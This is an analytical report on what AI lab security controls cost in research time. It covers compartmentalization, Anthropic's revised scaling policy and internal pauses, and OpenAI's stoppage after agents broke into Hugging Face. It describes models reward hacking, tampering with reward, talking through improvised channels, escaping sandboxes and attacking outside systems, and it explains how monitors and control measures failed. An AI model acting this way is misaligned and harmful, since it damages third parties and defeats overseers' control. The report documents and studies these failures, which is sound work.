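With no compartments, a researcher who wants another team's recipe sends a message, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can see. At level 1, messages are encrypted and the system keeps a log, but she can still read all of the other team's files. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. No software enforces this, so it depends on the managers' judgment.

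Level 3 makes the practice formal. Each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone inside the other compartment writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software flags the transfer because it is the first between the two groups. The lab also screens new staff, bans the use of personal devices for AI research and requires people to clear their desks.

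By level 4, two people must approve her request. Each compartment has separate encryption keys, so someone who breaks into all of her team's servers learns nothing about the other team's work. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy, and the operating system tracks any document she writes from it. Staff now need approval for foreign travel, must disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure rooms. They may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor. That rule might set a smaller company back a good deal, but it would have little effect on a lab that can run its own model locally.

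At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to understand its technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at an agreed place. Anyone changing compartments has to go through a cooling-off period. These rules are stricter than those at Los Alamos, where even General Groves tolerated open discussion inside the fence.

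Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell this story mainly to show how much harder each step makes a thief's job. They don't say how long Dr. Chen waits for her answer at any level. She probably loses less from the delay than from seeing only a summary, which is limited to the question she asked and written by someone who doesn't know her data. If the recipe behaves oddly with a kind of text she knows well, she might have spotted the problem in the full document, but now neither team will. Answering each question also takes time from the people inside the compartment.

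Secure buildings, staff clearances and separate suppliers can take years to arrange, so labs spend time and money on them long before they provide any protection. At the top security level, each of the most sensitive compartments may need its own facility, vendors and cloud accounts.

### Whether the protection is worth it

The argument for accepting these costs rests on the value of research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, improvements in methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same chips went roughly three times as far each year. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will soon be out of date. Better methods may be especially useful to a rival state that is short of chips.

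Compartments also limit the damage from a trusted employee working for someone else, the attacker that labs find hardest to detect. Without compartments, a spy who joins one team may learn nearly all of the lab's secrets instead of only that team's.

However, many secrets don't last. A rival may discover the same method independently within months, and keeping it compartmented after that slows the lab without any benefit. A thief who lacks the computing, data and engineers to apply a stolen method also has little use for it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least partly to the company's own advances in methods, including distillation, which means training one model on the outputs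 of another. The case shows how valuable methods are, but also that a capable rival can make progress without access to another lab's compartmented research.

For a rough comparison, suppose compartments slow a lab's work on methods by 20%, a figure chosen for illustration. After a year the lab is about two and a half months behind where it would have been. If a year of better methods normally lets the lab do three times as much with the same computing, it can now do only 3^0.8, or about 2.4, times as much, and would need roughly 25% more computing to make up the difference. Suppose also that a complete theft would give one rival a full year of progress. The compartments then increase the lab's expected lead over that rival only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points.

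That test is demanding, but it is too lenient in one respect, because a slowdown sets the lab back against every competitor, while a theft may help only one. It is too harsh in other respects, because a thief might take several years' worth of methods at once, and the public may care much more about a hostile state acquiring them than about which American company is ahead. A lab acting only in its own interest would therefore probably choose less protection than a government would want.

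The calculation also depends heavily on how much the controls slow research. Sharing sensitive work only with the teams that need it, as at level 2, might slow a lab by 1% or less, so even a small drop in the risk of theft would justify it. Formal compartments make sense for a few methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon. Putting most of a lab's research under the rules of levels 4 and 5 is much harder to justify. The answer for any one lab depends on how valuable its secrets are, which outsiders can't easily judge.

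Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs that might need the highest security levels start early on the slow parts, such as buildings and staff screening. This costs money now but does little to slow research until the lab separates its teams.

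## February to July 2026: a dropped promise to pause, and stoppages inside the labs

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the company's strongest promise about slowing down, which was to stop training more capable models if its security fell too far behind them. Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections under the same policy in May 2025. Although no promise required it to, Anthropic interrupted its own work several times over the next few months.

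### What the old promise required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, covered the case in which a model turned out to need ASL-3 security before the company had it. Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. Until the required security was ready, Anthropic would not train any equally capable model. Staff would compare each model in pretraining with the one that had triggered the requirement, and would pause training if the new model became as capable.

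Only unfinished security work could pause training. If safeguards against customer misuse were unfinished, Anthropic could keep training the model but could not release it. The pause had no maximum length and would last until the security work was done, so the company would lose less research time if it started that work early. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and closely related tasks. At a hypothetical company of 2,000, that would be 100 to 200 people, though many would presumably be security specialists who had never done research.

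A footnote weakened the promise considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how this exception grew. The 2023 policy had allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover ordinary competitors. Many readers still thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

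When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described the operational burden of meeting the ASL-3 standard as reasonable, but gave no figure. The company was more worried about the next levels. The old policy required protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically speed up AI research, and RAND had said that no one could yet stop the most capable states. A lab that reached such a threshold on schedule might have had to pause for years.

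### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections in the first group. It moved security against state attackers, roughly RAND's level 4, to the second group and does not promise to reach that level alone.

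The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments. The Risk Report explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead despite the risks. It must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that do large-scale research fully autonomously. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve the report.

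Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, the policy defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
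- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Competitive pressure is strongest when a lab is level with a careless rival, but a lab in that position meets neither condition. To judge whether either condition is met, Anthropic has to know what is happening inside other companies, and it concedes that it will often not know enough.

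The new rule also changes how much research time Anthropic could lose to a pause. Under the old rule, a pause ended when the security work was finished, however long that took. Now a pause that Anthropic takes because it is ahead can end when a rival catches up. If its lead were three months (an invented figure), the pause might last about three months, whether or not the security was ready by then. This limits what Anthropic could lose to its competitors, but the danger could be unchanged when the pause ends.

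Anthropic revised the policy again in April, adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It called this mostly a clarification. The added sentence leaves managers free to stop work but specifies no conditions under which they must.

In July, Anthropic added compartmentalization to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to the policy's changelog. Until then, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Reports. Now Anthropic has to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts. The company said that as it grew, some of the information needed tighter handling because it was sensitive. That is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but employees are among the few people who can check a Risk Report against what the company does, and fewer of them can now check all of it.

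### Kaplan's reason and the critics' reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was its chief scientist and the officer responsible for the policy. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes him as saying that the company had hoped its promises would lead to a treaty or legislation, and that neither had come about. He also argued that if Anthropic alone stopped training frontier models, it would lose its credibility when speaking about the dangers.

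He argues that the danger to the public comes from all the leading models together, so if one lab stops and the others carry on, the least careful of them set the pace. The lab that stopped would also lose the frontier models it needs for safety research. This is persuasive if rivals would carry on and if a careful lab at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Anthropic has not shown that the second condition holds, and it would be hard for anyone to do so. Any other lab can make the same argument by pointing to Anthropic.

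Anthropic also had a more practical reason, which was that dangerous capabilities had proved harder to recognize than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

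The old policy made this uncertainty worse, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have stopped Anthropic's main work. According to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, wrote that the commitments were creating pressure to underplay what the models could do. At any lab, when a very disruptive control depends on a judgment call, the people making the call have a reason to decide that the control doesn't apply.

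Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, grants that the reasoning makes sense on its own terms. He objects to the new policy's repeated statement that Anthropic "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and thinks "will not" would be more accurate. The original policy was based on the principle that a company should not build what it can't confidently make safe, and Hashim thinks that principle has been abandoned. "Will not" is accurate for pausing, which a company can always do, but less accurate for the strictest security, which RAND thought no lab could yet achieve.

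Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it with reservations. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because keeping the promise and using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

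Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would really have paused, but they still think that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps drawn in regulators, whereas Anthropic will attract much less attention if it admits to high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release. The promise was therefore worth something even if it had only a modest chance of being kept. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest some less demanding promises it could have made instead, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

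### February: three days of training thrown away

The first interruption came in the same month as the new policy. While training a model called Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes even on tasks that didn't. It was also gaming another reward, one meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers.

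Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the task was supposed to teach. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the habits appeared, which lost three days of the run. It then changed the environments responsible and resumed training.

Three days is the most precise figure Anthropic has given for any of these interruptions, but it doesn't include the time engineers spent finding and fixing the environments, or what the company would have lost by carrying on. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a similar tendency to reward hack, which Anthropic did not detect until late in training. By then a lab has to discard far more work, try to train the habit out, or release the model with it. Anthropic probably lost less by catching the problem after three days than it would have in any of these cases.

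The rollback was quality control. It changed what the model learned and had no effect on what the model could reach.

### April: a month without changes to training environments

By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than staff could check them and filter out or fix the faults. Automated reviewers looked for faults, but a person had to rule on every environment they flagged. The company also found that, in a fraction of its runs, it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Labs try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

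In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the software underneath them and wrote a specification that every reward and environment now has to meet. The teams that owned environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. During the freeze Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

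The freeze applied to changes, not to training itself. Anthropic did not say how much training continued on environments that already worked, so a month is best read as an upper limit on the training time lost. The freeze would have most affected researchers with a new task to try.

The company also benefited from the repairs, because a broken task uses computing and teaches the model little or nothing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the faulty environments used a tenth of all RL computing and taught nothing useful. Repairing them would then recover about three days of training in every 30, so even a full month lost to the freeze would be made up in ten months. The true saving is probably smaller, because a model can still learn something from a task with a flawed reward, but the freeze probably also took less than a month of training time.

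Anthropic also tested what can happen without such checks. It deliberately trained a model from its larger Opus class on 80 real environments in which a model could cheat or already had. It then tested the model in simulated security incidents, with another model simulating the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

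So quality control probably helps with containment, since a model that hasn't learned to cheat is less likely to try to get past the controls. The experiment does not show how much the April freeze helped, because all 80 of its environments were open to cheating, whereas most of the production mix was sound and some of the flagged environments were merely broken. Anthropic itself only suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents.

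The chain-of-thought repair is more directly connected to containment, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only as long as that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

### April to early summer: security before research

In early April Anthropic's security team also began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection was improving. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and new infrastructure was being built quickly.

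Anthropic reassigned researchers and about 150 product engineers, and had its product teams pause most new features. Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria prevent a team from calling the work finished just because a deadline has arrived, but they also make it hard to predict how long the interruption will last. If the 150 engineers were away for an average of ten weeks (an assumed figure), the company gave up about 29 engineer-years of work, most of which would have gone into products.

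Anthropic tightened containment as a result. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and the isolated environments in which programs run are more restrictive. Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also added monitoring to its machines to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens.

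The effort also delayed other security work. The Roadmap included a "moonshot" project to build a prototype research environment under extreme security. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that the people involved could work on broad, ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more good sooner. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. In October it reported that it had built the prototype environments and run work in them to test how much they would reduce productivity. Nearly every other control lacks such a measurement, but Anthropic did not give the result.

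| Interruption | What stopped or was lost | How long | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February rollback | Part of the Mythos Preview training run | Three days | Quality control |
| April freeze | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | Quality control |
| Spring security effort | Most new product features, some research | Until each team met its criteria, mostly by early summer | Containment and access limits |
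| Moonshot postponement | A prototype high-security research environment | Deadline moved by four and a half months | Freeing staff for broader security work |

All of these interruptions were fairly short or partial, and Anthropic had good commercial reasons for each, since customers don't want a model that cheats and a stolen model is a loss to its owner. The old promise was meant for a harder case, in which Anthropic would have had to stop training for a long time while its rivals continued. Nothing in these months tested whether it would do so without a promise. Anthropic also published its account of the rollback, the freeze and the security effort on August 31, after its models had broken into other organizations' systems, when it had a strong reason to show that it could put safety before speed.

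The lab said its spring work had missed one important area, the environments in which it and its partners tested models. After the incidents, it also paused its higher-risk RL environments.

### Why agents make access limits more expensive

Anthropic said the growth of its own agents was another reason for the security effort. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each step. By April, Anthropic's staff were using so many agents that the company's traditional ways of controlling access and monitoring activity no longer suited the scale.

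Approval rules were tolerable when people did all the work. A researcher might need permission a few times a day, and she could read a paper while she waited. If she runs ten agents, each may reach a restricted file or a blocked website many times a day, and it does nothing while it waits for approval. If she has to approve the requests herself, they also interrupt her work.

Tighter permissions increase the number of requests. An agent that works through a researcher's account can reach everything she can, which is far more than most tasks need. It is safer to give the agent only the access its current task needs, but nobody can predict that perfectly, so the agent will have to request more.

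In this example with invented numbers, one reviewer handles a research group's requests and takes an average of two minutes on each, so she can handle 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random, at an average of *a* an hour, and she can handle *c* an hour, a standard formula gives the average wait in hours as *a* ÷ (*c* × (*c* − *a*)). The formula assumes that some reviews take much longer than others.

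| Situation | Requests an hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average wait | Requests waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 1.3 |
| People and a few agents | 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 8 |
| People and more agents | 40 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | 10 more every hour |
| Same, with 84% fewer requests | 6.4 | 21% | Half a minute | Fewer than 1 |
| Same 40 requests, one minute each | 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 1.3 |

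Going from 20 requests an hour to 27 adds about a third to the reviewer's work but makes everyone wait more than four times as long, because a busy reviewer has little slack to catch up after a run of requests. At 40 an hour she never catches up. After an eight-hour day, 80 requests are waiting, and she would need another two hours and 40 minutes to clear them.

The fourth row uses the 84% fall in permission prompts that Anthropic measured when it sandboxed Claude Code. With that reduction, one reviewer can easily serve the whole group. This estimate is probably too optimistic for research. A sandbox removes routine requests and leaves those that cross its boundary, which are likely to take longer than two minutes to judge. Anthropic also measured the fall in a programming tool, where much of the work stays inside one folder. An experiment that needs model weights or a large cluster would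 cross boundaries more often.

In the last row, the reviewer solves the problem by spending half as long on each request. This requires no purchases or rule changes, and the figures look excellent, but she is no longer checking properly. Claude Code users also paid less attention as the prompts multiplied, and something similar may have happened with Anthropic's training environments. In some cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not blame haste, but a long queue of warnings, many of them false, makes such mistakes more likely. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should improve the decisions but will probably lengthen the queue unless the warnings also become more accurate.

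Hiring more reviewers helps only while the number of agents grows slowly. At 400 requests an hour, the group in the example would need at least 14 reviewers. Anthropic therefore uses software for much of the checking. It runs its most autonomous internal agents either in sandboxes or under classifiers, programs that judge whether an action is safe. Another automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they go into use. These checks can keep up with the agents, but they require more computing. They also make mistakes, and if the reviewing model is similar to the one it reviews, both may miss the same things.

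A lab can also stop using a model internally, as OpenAI did with a long-horizon model (one intended for long tasks). On July 20 it disclosed that it had paused the model and then restored it on a limited basis. Such a pause takes labour away from harmless projects and can waste work in progress, since a model stopped a day and a half into a two-day task may have to start again. Restoring the model for some uses first recovers part of that labour before the lab is ready to trust the model with its other uses.

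## July and August 2026: OpenAI stops work to rebuild its research environment

On the same day, July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Over about the next six weeks, OpenAI halted research, rebuilt its research systems and decided what could restart.

### Eight weeks of warnings

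OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, without the safeguards it puts on models for customers, to measure the most the models could do. Some agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and searched for answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and took a limited amount of private data, which did not improve their scores. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time, also took part.

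The first signs came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an improvised channel and agents using the internet when they should have had no access. The leaders who handled the later response did not grasp how much this mattered, as OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 an alert led responders to the cyber tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 5 security staff found that agents had compromised a shared internal service, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. The tests restarted on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The alert that led to the discovery of the break-in came on July 19, six days after the break-in ended and nearly eight weeks after the sighting in May.

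Stopping the tests in June would have delayed one line of work. By July 20, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company had to stop far more work. OpenAI stopped the tests for about two days in July, but this was not enough, because it fixed the faults it had found and restarted without understanding what the agents had been doing. A longer investigation then would have further delayed the cyber tests but might have avoided much of the August stoppage.

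The test also contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Removing them would have taken away much of the reason to look for a way out. It would also have removed the very hard but solvable tasks, which a lab needs most as its models improve.

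### July 20 to 29: stopping the runs

OpenAI first stopped the cyber test and blocked anyone in the company from running it. It required every job in the affected research environment to use a stronger sandbox, at first with no outgoing connections. It also paused inference with its frontier models on its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

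That rule covers much of modern AI research. Training a model to fix software bugs would have stopped, because the model has to run the code it writes, but experiments in which a model only answers written questions could have continued.

OpenAI restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly", though it did not say how many days this took. It then examined each workload (a job or group of jobs on its computers) to decide whether it could resume safely. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Los Alamos had restarted its work in much the same way, and auditors could later count how many activities resumed each month, but OpenAI has not published such a count.

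OpenAI took longer to shut down the research model than to shut down the test. By July 23 staff reported that they had stopped all workloads using that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25 OpenAI halted all training and inference for the model and for others derived from it. On July 29 staff shut down one more saved version, which they had since found still in use although nobody had listed it. Los Alamos had made the opposite inventory error, listing disks that did not exist.

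OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests across the whole company by type of task, agent or workload. These tools should reduce risk and save research time, because a lab that can stop one kind of test everywhere has less need to stop its other work.

### The August pauses

In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The article also reports OpenAI's August 7 announcement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

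"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets precautions according to how dangerous a model might be. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. From August 7, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra and to other cyber-related research, and paused any work that did not meet them. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

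According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. OpenAI's pause is weak evidence in favour of written promises, because the company had just had a serious breach and would have had good reason to slow down without any policy. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

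On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models meant for deployment. It did not say when the pause began. The Guardian asked when the slowdown had started and when the normal pace would resume, but got no reply, according to NEXTA's *OpenAI slows down training after its AI carried out hack*.

The largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wanted to finish securing the environment and gather more evidence about how its models behaved. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Heath, for *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment". The run restarted on August 28. OpenAI has not said when the hold began or when the run would otherwise have started. If the hold began on July 20, it lasted 39 days.

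### What the new controls stop and what they make harder

OpenAI designed the new environment on the assumption that any one barrier may fail. Three of the changes affect a researcher's day directly.

Workload isolation keeps an experiment from interfering with the machine it runs on or with other experiments. OpenAI had been running model-written code in containers, which give each program its own files and tools but normally share the host machine's operating system. It now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, so code that escapes its workspace still has to escape a simulated computer. The virtual machine requirement also covers software that a model's output might compromise, possibly including the program that scores an answer.

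A researcher may therefore have to separate a scoring program from the code it scores and pass results between them through a narrow channel. She may also see less of what went wrong when an attempt fails. The extra start-up time should matter less. If each virtual machine adds two seconds, an experiment with a million attempts uses 23 more days of machine time, but with 1,000 sandboxes running at once it takes only 33 minutes longer. Rewriting the experiment probably takes the researcher days, though she has to do it only once.

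Network isolation keeps a compromised program away from the internet and the lab's other networks. Blocking direct connections was not enough in July, because workloads could still reach shared services and other systems that had their own connections. OpenAI now enforces limits independently at the sandbox and at the cluster. High-risk workloads can never access the live internet, but they may use saved web pages if the work needs them. Other research can fetch live pages case by case.

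This is hardest on anyone training a model to use the web, since a store of saved pages will always lack some page that a task requires. It can also prompt a model to try to get around the block, as one agent did in May when it had no internet access and received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents it could not reach. OpenAI found that models in training increasingly probed their surroundings when tools or connections were missing, and that they sometimes earned a reward for doing so. Each new network restriction will break some tasks, and if researchers don't repair them, the restriction may teach models to look for ways past it. A lab that tightens its network should therefore plan to repair tasks too, which is slow work, as Anthropic's month-long freeze in April suggests.

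Reducing standing access limits what an intruder gains by taking over an account or a program. It also leads to more access requests, as Anthropic found with its agents. An overnight job may stop at a file that nobody included in its permissions, and the researcher won't find out until morning. OpenAI has not published how many permissions it removed or how long staff now wait for new ones.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

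Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored most use of its internal coding agents and many of its frontier RL runs, but not the tests from which the agents escaped. It now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement has covered all inference with tools since August 7.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This new rule makes pausing the default. In June, the staff on call let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

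How much research time these pauses take depends on how often staff fail to clear an alert, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If a large run set off two of the most serious alerts a week, staff failed to clear a quarter of them, and each pause lasted six hours, the run would lose 2 × 0.25 × 6 = 3 hours a week, or just under 2% of its time. If every alert led to a full-day pause, it would lose 29%. The 30-minute limit matters much less than how accurate the alerts are and how long a restart takes.

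For now, the rule relies on people who may be under pressure to keep an expensive run going. OpenAI is working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident and improving the monitoring's ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

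### What a 20% overhead means

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Press accounts often shortened this. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, omits what the 20% is a share of, and Forlini described it as an extra burden on "aspects of training". Heath pointed out that it is not 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference.

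Suppose a lab has a fixed computing budget and monitors a share *m* of its planned computing. Every 100 units of planned work then need 100 + 20*m* units of computing. If the lab shrinks everything in proportion, its research output falls by 0.2*m* ÷ (1 + 0.2*m*).

If half the planned computing is monitored inference, 100 units of work need 110 units of computing, so the lab's output falls by about 9% (100 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.91). If all of it is monitored inference, output falls by about 17%. The 50% share is an assumption. Because the overhead varies between workloads, the table also gives results for overheads of 10% and 30%.

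| Monitored share of planned computing | Loss at 10% overhead | Loss at 20% overhead | Loss at 30% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 25% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 100% | 9% | 17% | 23% |

The bottom row is unrealistic for a whole lab, because pretraining involves little inference and even an RL run uses some of its compute to update the model. A single evaluation that consists entirely of a model using tools could come close to it. On the same chips, a 30-day evaluation would then take 36 days.

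The lab doesn't have to cut all its work by the same proportion. If it keeps unmonitored work at the planned level, the monitored half takes the whole cut and shrinks by 17%. It can also spend more on chips to avoid losing research. OpenAI was already monitoring some of this work before July, so part of the 20% isn't new, and the change since the summer is smaller than the figures in the table.

A 9% loss from monitoring amounts to about 33 days of research a year. The August stoppage was partial, so it probably took less than that from OpenAI's total output. At that rate, monitoring would save research time only if it prevented more than one such stoppage a year. If only a tenth of the computing is monitored inference, the yearly loss is about a week, and preventing one stoppage every few years might be enough. The stronger reason for monitoring is that it might prevent harm to companies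 like Hugging Face. The new controls did not end the stoppages, and OpenAI paused again in September.

OpenAI has not let outsiders check the 20% figure for monitoring. It also has a poor record on an earlier 20% figure, its 2023 pledge of computing for a team working on the control of future AI. Half a dozen people familiar with that team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised amount, and one said there had never been clear metrics for calculating it. The monitoring figure is better defined because OpenAI has said what it is a share of, but outsiders cannot calculate the cost without knowing the size of that share.

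### The order in which work resumed

OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the rebuilt environments first, so researchers studying the models' misbehaviour could start work before others. The company needed their results to decide whether the largest run could restart.

| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Right after the incident | A limited path reopened "fairly quickly"; OpenAI then reviewed each workload |
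| The research model behind much of the break-in | July 23 to 29 | OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage |
| RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Start date not disclosed | Resumed after two weeks |
| Astra and cyber workloads below the stricter standard | From August 7 | Many still paused on August 18 |
| Largest planned RL run | Start date not disclosed | Restarted August 28 |
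| Some smaller experimental training runs | Start date not disclosed | Still held back on September 1 |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted while some smaller experiments were still waiting, as the last two rows show. This is surprising, because small experiments would seem safer to restart first. OpenAI did not explain the order, but one large run may be easier to secure than dozens of small ones that each use different tools, and it probably matters more to the company's next product. If these are the reasons, the longest delays fell on exploratory research, where a lost month is hardest to notice because nobody knew what the work would find.

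Forlini reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the stoppage, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* concluded that the stoppage did not amount to a development freeze. Work in the restricted areas resumed slowly. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". On August 26 OpenAI described some research workloads as "slowly resuming".

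### How great was the "great cost"?

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting the new standards had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". Eight days later it called the cost and delays "significant". It has disclosed the two-week RL pause, the restart date of its largest run and the estimate for monitoring. It has said that the engineering was substantial and that it redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many people moved or for how long. It has not published the financial cost, how many workloads it paused or how much computing stood idle.

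The only dollar estimate comes from experts outside OpenAI, who told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is between 5% and 19% of the $78 million that RAND's report cites for training GPT-4, a much older model. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time, the rebuilt systems and the delayed research, so it doesn't show whether the total cost was large.

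Lost computing time may have been a small part of what OpenAI lost, since a lab can often use the chips from a paused run for something else, and OpenAI had plenty of other work. Delay was probably the larger part. The only public sign of it is that Astra's release slipped by "a certain number of weeks", as an OpenAI spokesperson said on September 1 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was.

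It is also unclear how much of the delay the break-in caused. The spokesperson explained the delay by saying that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. Two weeks earlier, the company had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. These statements could both be true if Astra would have needed most of the safeguards anyway. In that case, the break-in mainly forced OpenAI to stop research and quickly build safeguards that it might otherwise have built over several months while research continued.

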